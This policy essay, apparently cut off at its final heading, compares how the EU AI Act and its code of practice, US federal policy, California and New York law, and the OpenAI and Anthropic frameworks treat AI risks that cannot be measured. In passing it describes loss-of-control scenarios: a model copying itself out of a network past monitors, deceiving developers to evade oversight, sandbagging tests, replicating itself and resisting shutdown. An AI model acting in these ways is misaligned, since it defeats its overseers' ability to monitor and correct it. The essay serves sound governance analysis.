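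A safety limit based on what is feasible can still leave people in danger. When OSHA tightened its asbestos limit in 1994, it estimated that exposure at the new level over a whole career would cause 3.4 extra cancer deaths per thousand workers. The agency considered this a significant risk but did not think industry could reliably achieve a lower level. It allowed the work to continue with further precautions, such as protective equipment and training.

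Congress took a tougher approach to cars. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required manufacturers to cut carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel in the exhaust of new cars by 90% from the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by as much a year later. No manufacturer had a system ready for mass production that could achieve these cuts. Lawyers call such a law "technology-forcing" because it sets the result first and leaves industry to find the means. Lee Iacocca, then a senior executive at Ford, warned that the bill could stop car production after January 1975 and do irreparable damage to the economy.

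The catastrophe Iacocca predicted did not happen. Production continued, and most new American cars in the 1975 model year had catalytic converters, which turn exhaust pollutants into less harmful gases. But he was right that the deadline was too early, and industry missed it. The Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to grant a one-year delay if the technology was not available, and the agency did so in 1973 after a court told it to reconsider an earlier refusal. Congress then postponed the standards again. New cars met the limits for unburnt fuel and carbon monoxide around 1980 and 1981, five or six years late, and Congress weakened the limit for nitrogen oxides.

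Technology-forcing laws can also fail. In 1990 California required that 2% of the cars large manufacturers sold there in 1998 produce no exhaust. Batteries were still too heavy and expensive, and in 1996 the state dropped the targets for the years before 2003. The successes are better known than the failures, so they are weak evidence about how often industry will find a solution.

In the exhaust case, regulators could measure what came out of the tailpipe. An AI law could similarly require a filter against dangerous biology requests to withstand 1,000 hours of attacks by specialists, even if no existing filter can. Nobody could write an equivalent requirement for preventing an AI system from escaping human control, because nobody knows what to measure. Technology-forcing therefore works best when the risk is measurable but the safeguard doesn't exist yet. When the risk can't be measured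 either, regulators have to rely on other duties, such as explaining the danger, restricting what the system can access or delaying its release. Some AI companies have promised to halt development if they have no adequate safeguard.

Car makers had a little under four years before the first deadline and could sell their existing models in the meantime. An AI developer may release several new models in one year, and a distant deadline would leave any released before it without the safeguard. An immediate deadline would work as a ban until somebody invented the safeguard.

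### Feasibility in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has its own feasibility standard for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan, and separate rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must identify and analyse the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must also consider foreseeable misuse, and update the analysis with data collected after the system goes on sale. These duties apply even if nobody has demonstrated the harm, which contradicts the listing claim.

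Article 9(3) then narrows the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design and development, or by giving users adequate technical information. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The company can check whether the software unfairly marks down older people and change the training data, so that risk is covered. But if most employers buy similar software, an applicant rejected by one program may be rejected everywhere. One company probably cannot prevent this through its own design, so it could argue that the risk falls outside Article 9.

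This is the closest the article comes to the limiting rule, but it excludes less than it may seem to. The test is whether the provider can reduce a risk, even if no one has proved or measured it. A warning in the instructions counts as technical information and can reduce many risks a little. The provider also has to examine a risk to know whether a better design would help. However, a provider that wants to do little could decide too quickly that a problem is beyond its control, and few outsiders would see the reasoning.

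Under Article 9(5), the provider must eliminate or reduce the risks through design "as far as technically feasible", add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. The feasibility limit resembles the safeguard claim, but the same paragraph also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. If the applicant software still treats disabled people so unfairly that the remaining risk is unacceptable, the provider cannot comply by showing that no better method exists. It has to change what the software is for or keep it off the market. US workplace law, by contrast, let companies go on exposing workers to asbestos at a level that OSHA itself considered significantly dangerous.

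Ebers (2024) argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Act relies too little on empirical evidence, fails to weigh risks against benefits and fixes its risk categories in advance, so that it regulates some systems too heavily and others too lightly. CCIA Europe, an industry association, supported his research. His criticism is strongest when applied to the categories, since a system can fall into one of them without posing much danger in a particular use. It is weaker when applied to Article 9, which requires providers to examine the risks of their own system.

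### What experts consider feasible

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 safeguards that developers of large general-purpose models could adopt. The experts rated how well each would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical services, damage to democratic processes, threats to public safety such as biological and nuclear weapons, and harmful discrimination. At least 91% considered each safeguard technically feasible.

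The most popular measure was reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, which between 70% and 91% of the experts thought would be effective, depending on the risk. Between 70% and 86% thought the same of assessing risks before release, and between 51% and 84% thought so of filtering what users type and what the model answers.

The 91% figure probably includes experts who had not thought about feasibility. Experts rated each measure from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or chose "I don't know" or "not feasible". They were supposed to choose "not feasible" if scientific or technical understanding was insufficient to apply the measure robustly, but they were apparently not asked separately to confirm that a measure was feasible. Uuk and colleagues also told them to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator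 supervised them. These assumptions remove many of the practical obstacles that a company would mention.

The choice of safeguards also made a high figure likely. The researchers looked for measures that experts had recommended, including ones that some companies already used. Several, such as protecting whistleblowers or setting up a risk committee, need no new technology, so few experts were likely to call them technically impossible.

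The sample is another weakness. Only a quarter of the 303 people the researchers approached took part, and those most worried about AI may have been the most willing to answer. People from industry made up 17.2% of those approached but only 7.9% of those who replied, or about six people. Three of the six authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned for a pause in AI development.

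An opinion survey like this can show that many specialists reject the claim that developers can do nothing useful about systemic risks. Measuring how much any safeguard reduces a risk would take different evidence, such as attacks on real filters or comparisons of incident rates, because a filter can be easy to install and still fail against a determined expert.

The answers also depend on what "feasible" means. One of the 27 measures was to have an outside body set a limit and to prepare to stop development or deployment immediately if a model crossed it, and 97% of the experts considered this feasible. A company can certainly stop, but stopping is not a "feasible safeguard" if the term covers only safeguards that allow the release to go ahead.

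## How public AI rules treat risks that cannot be measured

Article 9 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems such as hiring software. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice. The code's drafters therefore had to decide what a company must do when a systemic risk has no good test. US federal policy relies mainly on voluntary measures, and the question arises in a risk management framework and in the mandate of a government testing centre. California and New York, by contrast, have addressed it in law.

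### The dispute over the EU's list of risks

The European Commission appointed independent experts to draft the code, including Yoshua Bengio, who also led the *International AI Safety Report*. About 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The experts wrote three drafts and a final text. They disagreed with many stakeholders about which risks every company should have to assess, especially risks to fundamental rights.

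| Version | Risks every signatory has to assess | Discrimination, privacy and other fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, discrimination | Large-scale discrimination is on the single list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, illegal discrimination, loss of human oversight (including automated AI research) | Discrimination is compulsory, and privacy is on a second list of risks to consider |
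| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, loss of control | All on an optional list |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | One of five types of risk that a company must consider when it draws up its own list |

CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* dates the first draft to 14 November 2024. Five weeks later, the drafters split its single list of risks in two and explained how they had chosen the compulsory ones. Two of their considerations in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) concerned measurement. Methods for assessing the risk should exist, or developers should reasonably be able to create them, and earlier work should have shown that at least some aspects of the risk can be assessed. This is much weaker than limiting assessment to what is feasible and already researched,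 because the drafters accepted partial tests and tests that nobody had built yet. Loss of human oversight stayed on the compulsory list. The drafters also accepted that a developer may be able to assess some risks that it cannot reduce by itself.

In the third draft, discrimination moved to the optional list. A company had to assess an optional risk only if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose the risk and the risk was specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities". The AI Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. An old, weak model can also discriminate, so on a narrow reading discrimination is not specific to these capabilities. The drafters added that the optional risks were better handled by other rules, including the AI Act's rules for AI systems, data protection law and the rules for large online platforms.

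Neither reason concerns measurement. Discrimination by AI is a demonstrated harm, and the drafters had considered it assessable three months earlier. Assessing loss of control remained compulsory, although nobody had observed a full case of it. A rule limiting assessment to what is technically feasible and already researched would have produced nearly the opposite result.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, answered both reasons within a week in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It argues that, under the Act, systemic risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. A biased model does more damage when thousands of companies build it into their products. CDT also cites research in which larger language models understood African-American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against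 its speakers. This finding covers only one kind of bias, but it contradicts the idea that discrimination is unrelated to advanced capabilities.

CDT's reply about other laws is stronger. A firm that sells hiring software based on another company's model usually cannot retrain that model. Article 9 covers only risks that the firm can reasonably reduce, so a bias that comes from the underlying model may be nobody's responsibility. The EU's platform law requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. CDT also pointed out that the outside assessors required by the draft would examine only the risks the company had selected, so they could miss one it had wrongly left out. In a joint letter, CDT (2025) warned that such a code would be a poor model for later technical standards.

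Industry wanted a shorter list of compulsory risks. Microsoft asked for manipulation to become optional because it depends on the product built around a model, and Hugging Face thought only cyberattacks were concrete enough to measure. The drafters kept all four risks compulsory, but the final text partly addresses Microsoft's objection. Besides testing a model under realistic conditions, developers that sell their own products based on it must monitor the model in those products after release. This works fairly well for a company that runs a popular chatbot, but a developer that publishes its model's weights may never see the conversations in which manipulation takes place.

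### From identifying a risk to deciding on release

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out the same sequence of steps for every systemic risk. Suppose a company about to release a new model is considering two risks, loss of control and discrimination in hiring.

The company first has to identify the risks. It must include loss of control, whatever the evidence, because that is one of the four "specified" risks. It compiles its own list of other risks from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code gives examples, including discrimination, privacy, public mental health, the environment and concentration of power. The company must also take account of near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not.

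The company then checks which risks on this working list are systemic in the legal sense. It must therefore consider discrimination in hiring, but may still drop it as not specific to the most advanced capabilities. Civil society secured a requirement that companies consider fundamental rights, but not that they assess them all the way to the release decision. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, so the company cannot drop a risk merely because nobody has demonstrated it. This conflicts with the listing claim.

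For each risk that remains, the company writes scenarios and tests the model using methods that are at least "state of the art". The code defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond accepted best practice. A company therefore can't choose an easy test just because its competitors use it. It may use a less advanced method only if that method conclusively rules the risk out. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to look for unexpected behaviour.

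Companies next model how the harm could happen and estimate its probability and severity. The third draft asked them to give figures where possible and to use their best efforts to express the compulsory risks as "systemic risk indicators", numerical measures that would give early warning. The final text allows numbers, words or both. A company with no valid test for loss of control can write "probability: unlikely, impact: high" and explain its reasons, but it can't leave the estimate out. This contradicts the testing claim, under which the company would not have to give an estimate.

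The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using "tiers", or levels of risk, that it has defined in advance. It must define each tier by what the model can do, and may add other criteria, such as how the model tends to behave or how large the estimated risk is. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The second draft required tiers for every risk a company identified. Some stakeholders objected that tiers did not suit every risk, so the drafters made an exception, which the final text keeps for risks that are not specified. If our company decides that discrimination is a systemic risk but does not fit into tiers, it may use other criteria, but it must use tiers for loss of control because that risk is specified.

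The company may go ahead only if it has determined that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. If it has not, or if it can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, it has to restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and start again from risk identification. Because the company has to show that the risk is acceptable, an unsettled question counts against release. Under the trigger claim, somebody would first have to show that the model was dangerous.

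The drafters knew that adequate safeguards might not exist. The second draft allowed a company to state that no safeguard yet existed for a risk tier. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) gave the example of a model that could fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state. Before its model reached that tier, the company would need security that could withstand routine operations by the most capable state hackers. According to the draft, such security did not exist and was still being researched. The example only illustrated how to set up a tier, but it contradicts the claim that required safeguards are limited to what is already feasible, because the requirement applies whether or not anyone can yet meet it.

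### Measurable tiers and the precautionary principle

The code's recitals, the opening paragraphs that guide its interpretation, recognise the importance of the precautionary principle, particularly for risks where missing or poor scientific data "does not yet permit a complete assessment". It seems odd that companies must set measurable tiers for some of these risks.

Part of the answer is that the two provisions apply at different stages. The recital's only stated practical consequence is that companies should extrapolate from the pace of AI adoption and improvement when they identify risks. For example, if today's agents could work alone for a day and that period had been doubling every few months, a company should consider what agents that work alone for a month could do, even though it has none to test. In Pfizer's case, EU ministers used the precautionary principle to ban a product.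 The code's recital is much less demanding, since it helps determine which dangers a company must examine.

A tier for a risk that cannot be measured is still measurable if people can tell whether the model has reached it, even if the result is a poor guide to the harm. For example, our company could define a tier for loss of control as completing at least half of a set of tasks in which the model tries to copy itself out of a simulated company network undetected by the monitoring software. Anyone with access to the model could check the score, although nobody knows how closely it tracks the chance of a real loss of control.

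Unlike judging each model as it comes, publishing the 50% limit in advance keeps the company from quietly deciding after seeing the results that 55% is harmless. But the company may also choose a tier because the ability it covers is easy to measure. The network test would miss a gradual loss of control in which people hand more and more decisions to AI agents and can no longer take them back.

The code partly makes up for weak measurement by requiring a safety margin. The margin must allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, the assessment having understated the risk, and people or the model getting around the safeguards. Suppose the model completes 38% of the network tasks. After earlier releases, better tools raised scores on similar tests by up to 10 percentage points, and outside testers usually got scores 5 points higher than the company's own staff did. Adding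 both gives 53%, so the company should treat the model as having reached the 50% tier.

The code does not specify the size of the margin, so its usefulness depends heavily on how honestly a company chooses it. A margin also works only if the test measures roughly the right thing. If the model recognises the test and deliberately does badly, adding 15 points to its score does not help. The company must therefore also justify why staying below its tiers makes the risk acceptable, which lets the AI Office object that the test is too narrow.

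Under the code, companies generally need independent evaluators for each systemic risk. If a company searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified, it may proceed without them. It must then count the missing outside evaluation as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The shortage of specialists that Microsoft complained about can therefore excuse a company from outside testing, but it also makes release harder to justify.

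The rules treat forecasts similarly. For each risk with tiers, a company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state its assumptions. The second draft called for forecasts of the tiers themselves, some of which could be defined by outcomes such as widespread economic damage. Stakeholders objected that outcomes are harder to predict than capabilities, and the third draft narrowed the forecasts to capabilities. This was a reasonable use of the feasibility argument, because nobody could forecast the outcomes well, while companies can at least compare capability forecasts with past trends.

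### Unmeasured risks in US federal policy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, applies to all kinds of AI and has four parts: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", an organisation chooses ways to measure the risks it has identified, starting with the most significant. It should document the risks it will not or cannot measure. It should also consider ways to track risks over time if they are hard to assess with current techniques or have no metric yet.

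The 2023 framework also states that being unable to measure a system's risks does not imply that the system is either high-risk or low-risk. NIST explains that a risk is hard to measure when people have not defined it well or do not understand it adequately. This difficulty reflects the limits of their knowledge and is little guide to how dangerous the risk is. Radon gas in cellars was no safer before anyone could detect it, while many frightening but obscure possibilities turn out to be trivial. By this principle, it is a mistake for a company to treat an unmeasured risk as zero or for a campaigner to treat it as proof of danger.

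A company that offers a companion chatbot might record that no test before release can show whether users will become emotionally dependent on it. It could then track how many people use the chatbot for more than four hours a day, and decide beforehand how large an increase would lead to a proper study. This takes little effort and produces evidence that would otherwise be lost. But a company can also record that it has not measured a risk and release the product without doing anything more. The framework recommends stopping development or deployment when risks are unacceptable, for example when catastrophic risks are present, but the company decides when that is the case, and nobody enforces the recommendation.

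The US government's testing centre, part of NIST, has a narrower focus. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Department of Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to evaluate AI capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign AI systems for hidden vulnerabilities. The centre still focuses on demonstrable risks under its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That name is in line with an instruction to federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) mentions.

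"Demonstrable" is wider than "demonstrated" because it can include a danger that someone could show but hasn't yet. The examples suggest that the department meant it this way. Nobody has documented an epidemic caused with the help of AI, but researchers can test whether a model solves virology problems. Showing what the earlier table calls a component ability therefore seems to be enough. Loss of control is not among the examples, but the wording would not necessarily exclude it, especially now that agents have broken into real companies during tests.

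The mandate also concerns what the government tests and does not limit what companies assess. A laboratory with a small staff has good reason to start with dangers it can test by experiment. But federal policy does not clearly assign anyone else to study the remaining risks. In the EU, a developer has to assess loss of control even if the AI Office has no test for it. An American company that follows only the centre's priorities could overlook that risk without breaking any commitment.

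Federal policy became somewhat more active in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had welcomed a new presidential order on the review of the most advanced, or "frontier", models. But the vice president made clear in September that the administration still prefers cooperation to regulation, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

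### "Foreseeable and material" risks in state law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess "catastrophic risk" and how they decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

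- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, carried out by the model without meaningful human oversight;
- the model evading the control of its developer or user.

A harm can be "foreseeable" even if nobody has observed it. "Material" presumably excludes risks too small or far-fetched to matter, but the law sets no minimum probability and does not require a valid test. A company can't omit the third item, loss of control, from its framework just because it is hard to measure. The company has more freedom than a signatory of the EU code in how it assesses the risk, because the law does not prescribe state-of-the-art methods or a safety margin.

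The limits on the definition concern the kind of harm more than the evidence for it. The harm must come from a single incident, so the definition excludes emotional dependence that develops in millions of users over several years, however well researchers measure it. The law also excludes information that people can find in substantially similar form in a source other than an AI model of this kind. This is a marginal-risk test with a fixed baseline, so a developer can defend dangerous instructions by showing that a library book contains substantially similar ones, but not by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives them too.

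The law also requires developers to report some unexpected behaviour. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, the developer must report it as a critical safety incident. Deception in a test designed to provoke it is exempt, so researchers do not have to report every successful experiment. But the exemption leaves unclear whether developers must report agents that misbehave unexpectedly in a test of something else, as OpenAI's did.

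New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed the RAISE Act. The bill would have barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused in certain ways. A court would have had to decide how much risk was reasonable, perhaps without a reliable estimate. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that removed this ban and largely followed California's approach. The amended act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and creates an office to oversee them. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

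The change in New York is a common compromise. Legislators were willing to make companies describe and report risks that nobody can measure, but not to let a court ban a release because of one. US environmental impact statements work similarly. The EU code goes further because a company may not proceed unless it can justify the risk as acceptable.

### Where the rules stand in December 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of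 Practice* (2025). The Code of Practice remains voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties, and signing does not conclusively prove compliance.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained these powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 2026). It has few people to examine the answers, since the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). A year earlier, in their statement on the European Commission's final text, the chairs of the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit. They also wanted a group to follow developments at the frontier of AI, which was then "nobody's job".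 Precaution based on future trends is hard to enforce if the regulator has no time to study them.

The Hugging Face break-in had already shown how much the regulator depends on companies. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese business news site Yicai (2026). Under the code, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning of the model's role. It must also keep records before anything goes wrong, because the relevant information may otherwise be lost.

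The EU has treated high-risk systems more cautiously. The AI Act relies on European standards bodies to write technical standards for these systems, and the standards were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties, including Article 9, should begin only after it had confirmed that standards or other support were available, with a final deadline in case they were not. The law that followed set fixed dates instead. Yicai reports that the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (originally August 2026) and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into already regulated products, such as machinery (originally August 2027).

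Delaying the rules until methods exist temporarily limits risk assessment to what is technically feasible. The delay spares companies from guessing what compliance means, but the discrimination the rules are meant to prevent continues in the meantime. Fixed dates are better than an open-ended wait for standards, because companies help write the standards and would otherwise gain from every delay. The EU had no finished standard for general-purpose models either, but it let the duties begin and used a code of practice to fill the gap.

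The most recent commitments in the United States come from the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to voluntary standards for internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord also covers protection against AI systems entering computers they are not supposed to access, and President Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times.

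The accord's standards for internal controls could cover risks that cannot be measured. An auditor can't verify that the chance of losing control of a model is below 1%, but can check whether a named person is responsible for the risk, whether specialists have reviewed the scenarios, and whether anyone can stop a release. Auditors can make these checks only if the standards require companies to include such risks in their risk lists. If the standards cover only risks with established tests, a company could pass its audit without considering the others.

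## How AI companies' frameworks treat risks that cannot be measured

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their first lists of risks in 2023 and 2024, before any law required them to, and each company decided for itself what to include. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to limiting assessment to what is technically feasible and already researched, because it gives a risk full treatment only if the risk can be measured.

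### Five conditions for a tracked risk

OpenAI gives full treatment to abilities that it calls Tracked Categories. It tests for them before each major release, sets thresholds for them and prepares safeguards in advance. An ability qualifies if the risk it creates meets five conditions:

- Plausible: somebody can identify a causal pathway from the ability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely track the potential for the harm.
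- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Net new: without advanced AI, the same people could not cause the harm on the same scale or at the same cost, using tools like those available in 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it once it has begun.

The last condition excludes most slow harms, as SB 53 does. OpenAI tracks three abilities: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). It removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 because it judged that the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. It now handles persuasion through its usage rules and misuse investigations.

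The measurability condition resembles the testing claim, but OpenAI applies it loosely. A model reaches the first self-improvement threshold if it has the same effect, compared with 2024, as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. No single test can show that effect, so OpenAI seems to require some useful tests for a tracked risk and to fill the gaps with judgement.

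### What happens to autonomous replication

In April 2025 OpenAI moved autonomous replication from Model Autonomy, a tracked category, to a second list called Research Categories, because the risk models for it were not yet mature enough for full tracking. Autonomous replication is a model's ability to survive on its own, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire the resources to keep running, while committing crimes that add up to severe harm. The Research Categories cover abilities that OpenAI cannot yet measure rigorously, along with some that do no direct harm but could weaken its safeguards.

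For a risk on the research list, OpenAI must still improve the risk model, work towards rigorous tests and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. It also reviews the research periodically, and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, decides whether the evidence justifies a change. But replication no longer has a threshold, a compulsory test before each major release or a predefined set of safeguards. The only response specified in the framework is to move replication back to the tracked list, and there is no deadline for the research.

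Other abilities on the research list have more influence on release decisions. If a model has reached a threshold in a tracked category and can also undermine its safeguards, OpenAI must show that the safeguards would still work. If a model may be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI must either overcome the underperformance or assume a cautious upper bound for the model's true score. A company can therefore count an ability against a release without having a valid test for it.

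Nuclear and radiological weapons are on OpenAI's research list because much of the expertise needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, so the company cannot fully study the risk by itself. Cooperation with a government might solve this problem, but better test design would not.

The research list partly addresses the worry that exempting unmeasurable risks rewards companies for not building tests, because OpenAI has promised to build them. But OpenAI loses nothing under the framework if it is slow. The exemption is also narrower than it looks, because an agent that spreads by breaking into computers, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, is using hacking skills, which OpenAI does track.

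Anthropic had made a similar change in October 2024. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company turned its replication threshold into a "checkpoint", which led to more testing but no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically. The company had decided that replication at the level it first had in mind did not call for those safeguards, a reason that had little to do with measurement.

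### The rule to halt development

Each tracked category has two thresholds. At the High threshold, a model significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the Critical threshold, a model creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards even during development.

When OpenAI wrote the framework, it had not worked out what safeguards would be adequate at the Critical threshold, so its default is to halt further development until it has specified them. This contradicts the safeguard claim, because the company is still required to have a safeguard even when none is known.

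The halt ends when OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards, which is easier than having them in place. A separate provision requires OpenAI to have safeguards in place that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. OpenAI writes both standards and judges whether it has met them. The company's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, under the oversight of a board committee.

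### A second framework, written for the law

In 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it meets its obligations under California's SB 53 and the EU code of practice. It covers the code's four compulsory risks, adding harmful manipulation and loss of control to cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. It also includes much smaller disasters than the first, because it uses SB 53's thresholds for deaths and damage.

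The law also led OpenAI to estimate the probability and severity of loss of control, and to describe three tiers of increasing danger. A model in the lowest tier can complete complex tasks but deceives people only in narrow situations that strongly prompt it to. One in the middle tier can do an expert's work over long periods and reliably evade many methods of detection. In the highest tier, a model outperforms the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably show whether it is escaping human control.

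OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. A model belongs in the highest tier if monitoring cannot reliably catch it, so a clean monitoring record cannot show that a model doesn't belong there. OpenAI would have to rely on other signs, such as how well the model does long projects or whether earlier models could already evade some monitors.

OpenAI covers manipulation in much less detail. It calls its approach exploratory and sets out no tiers. It estimates probability and severity for the other three risks but is still developing a way to assess this one. It argues that monitoring after release suits many of the risks better than testing before release, and gives influence operations as an example. This is reasonable for a campaign that uses hundreds of accounts, since a tester who reads single conversations would miss the pattern. But monitoring can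 begin only once people have the model, and OpenAI could do some useful testing before then, since researchers have run experiments on how far AI-written text changes people's minds.

The EU code requires risk tiers and an estimate for manipulation. OpenAI's document is a public summary of a longer framework, which may contain more. On the public evidence, the law has widened OpenAI's assessment of loss of control but has so far added little on manipulation beyond the heading and a promise of further work.

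### Treating a threshold as crossed

Companies also need a rule for tests that give no clear answer, such as a basic biology test that a model has passed. OpenAI's approach is the opposite of the trigger claim. It says that in such cases it has treated a model as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that the model had done so, even without direct evidence.

Anthropic had prepared for this situation in its policy, which groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The third, ASL-3, is for models that could help people with a basic technical background make chemical or biological weapons. The original 2023 policy relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced them with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough below the threshold, so inconclusive evidence then counted in favour of stronger safeguards.

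Claude Opus 4 was the first model for which Anthropic could not make that case. In the small planning trial described earlier, the model had clearly improved participants' written plans, but the trial involved no laboratory work. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model had passed the threshold, though it had not established this. In May 2025 it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, including filters that check users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous biology and chemistry, and tighter security against theft of the model.

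Two months later OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. A system meets OpenAI's High threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's evidence came mainly from tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting and from assessments by specialists. The company said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent met the threshold, but it classified the system as High anyway and applied the corresponding safeguards.

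Both decisions required fairly little sacrifice, because the companies had filters ready and could sell the models with them switched on. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had managed this alone and at a reasonable cost. If the alarm was false, the filters could still block legitimate biologists, but neither company had to give up its product.

The Critical threshold was a harder test, because reaching it can stop development. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was developing. A model with that ability could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow down work on Astra until it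 had the right safeguards. This is milder than the halt in the framework, although OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was over the threshold.

OpenAI reached that conclusion on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model two days later, less than four weeks after the first announcement, with protections against harmful hacking that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened. OpenAI had promised in the framework to provide an update before any model became Critical, and according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the framework in mid-August.

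The precautionary rule led OpenAI to increase testing and security weeks before it was sure about the model. But the quick release also shows how much depends on who decides whether the new safeguards are good enough. If the same company sets the standard, builds the safeguards and grades them, it may end a halt whenever that is convenient. A halt may equally be short because the engineers worked fast, and outsiders need access to the evidence to tell which.

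A company can treat a threshold as crossed only if it has defined one. OpenAI could do this for biology and hacking because it had already described the dangerous levels and the response to each. It cannot do so for autonomous replication because the *Preparedness Framework* sets no threshold for it. Treating thresholds as crossed therefore protects against weak tests for risks that a company already tracks, but not against risks it left untracked because it had no tests for them.

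### Why Anthropic replaced its policy

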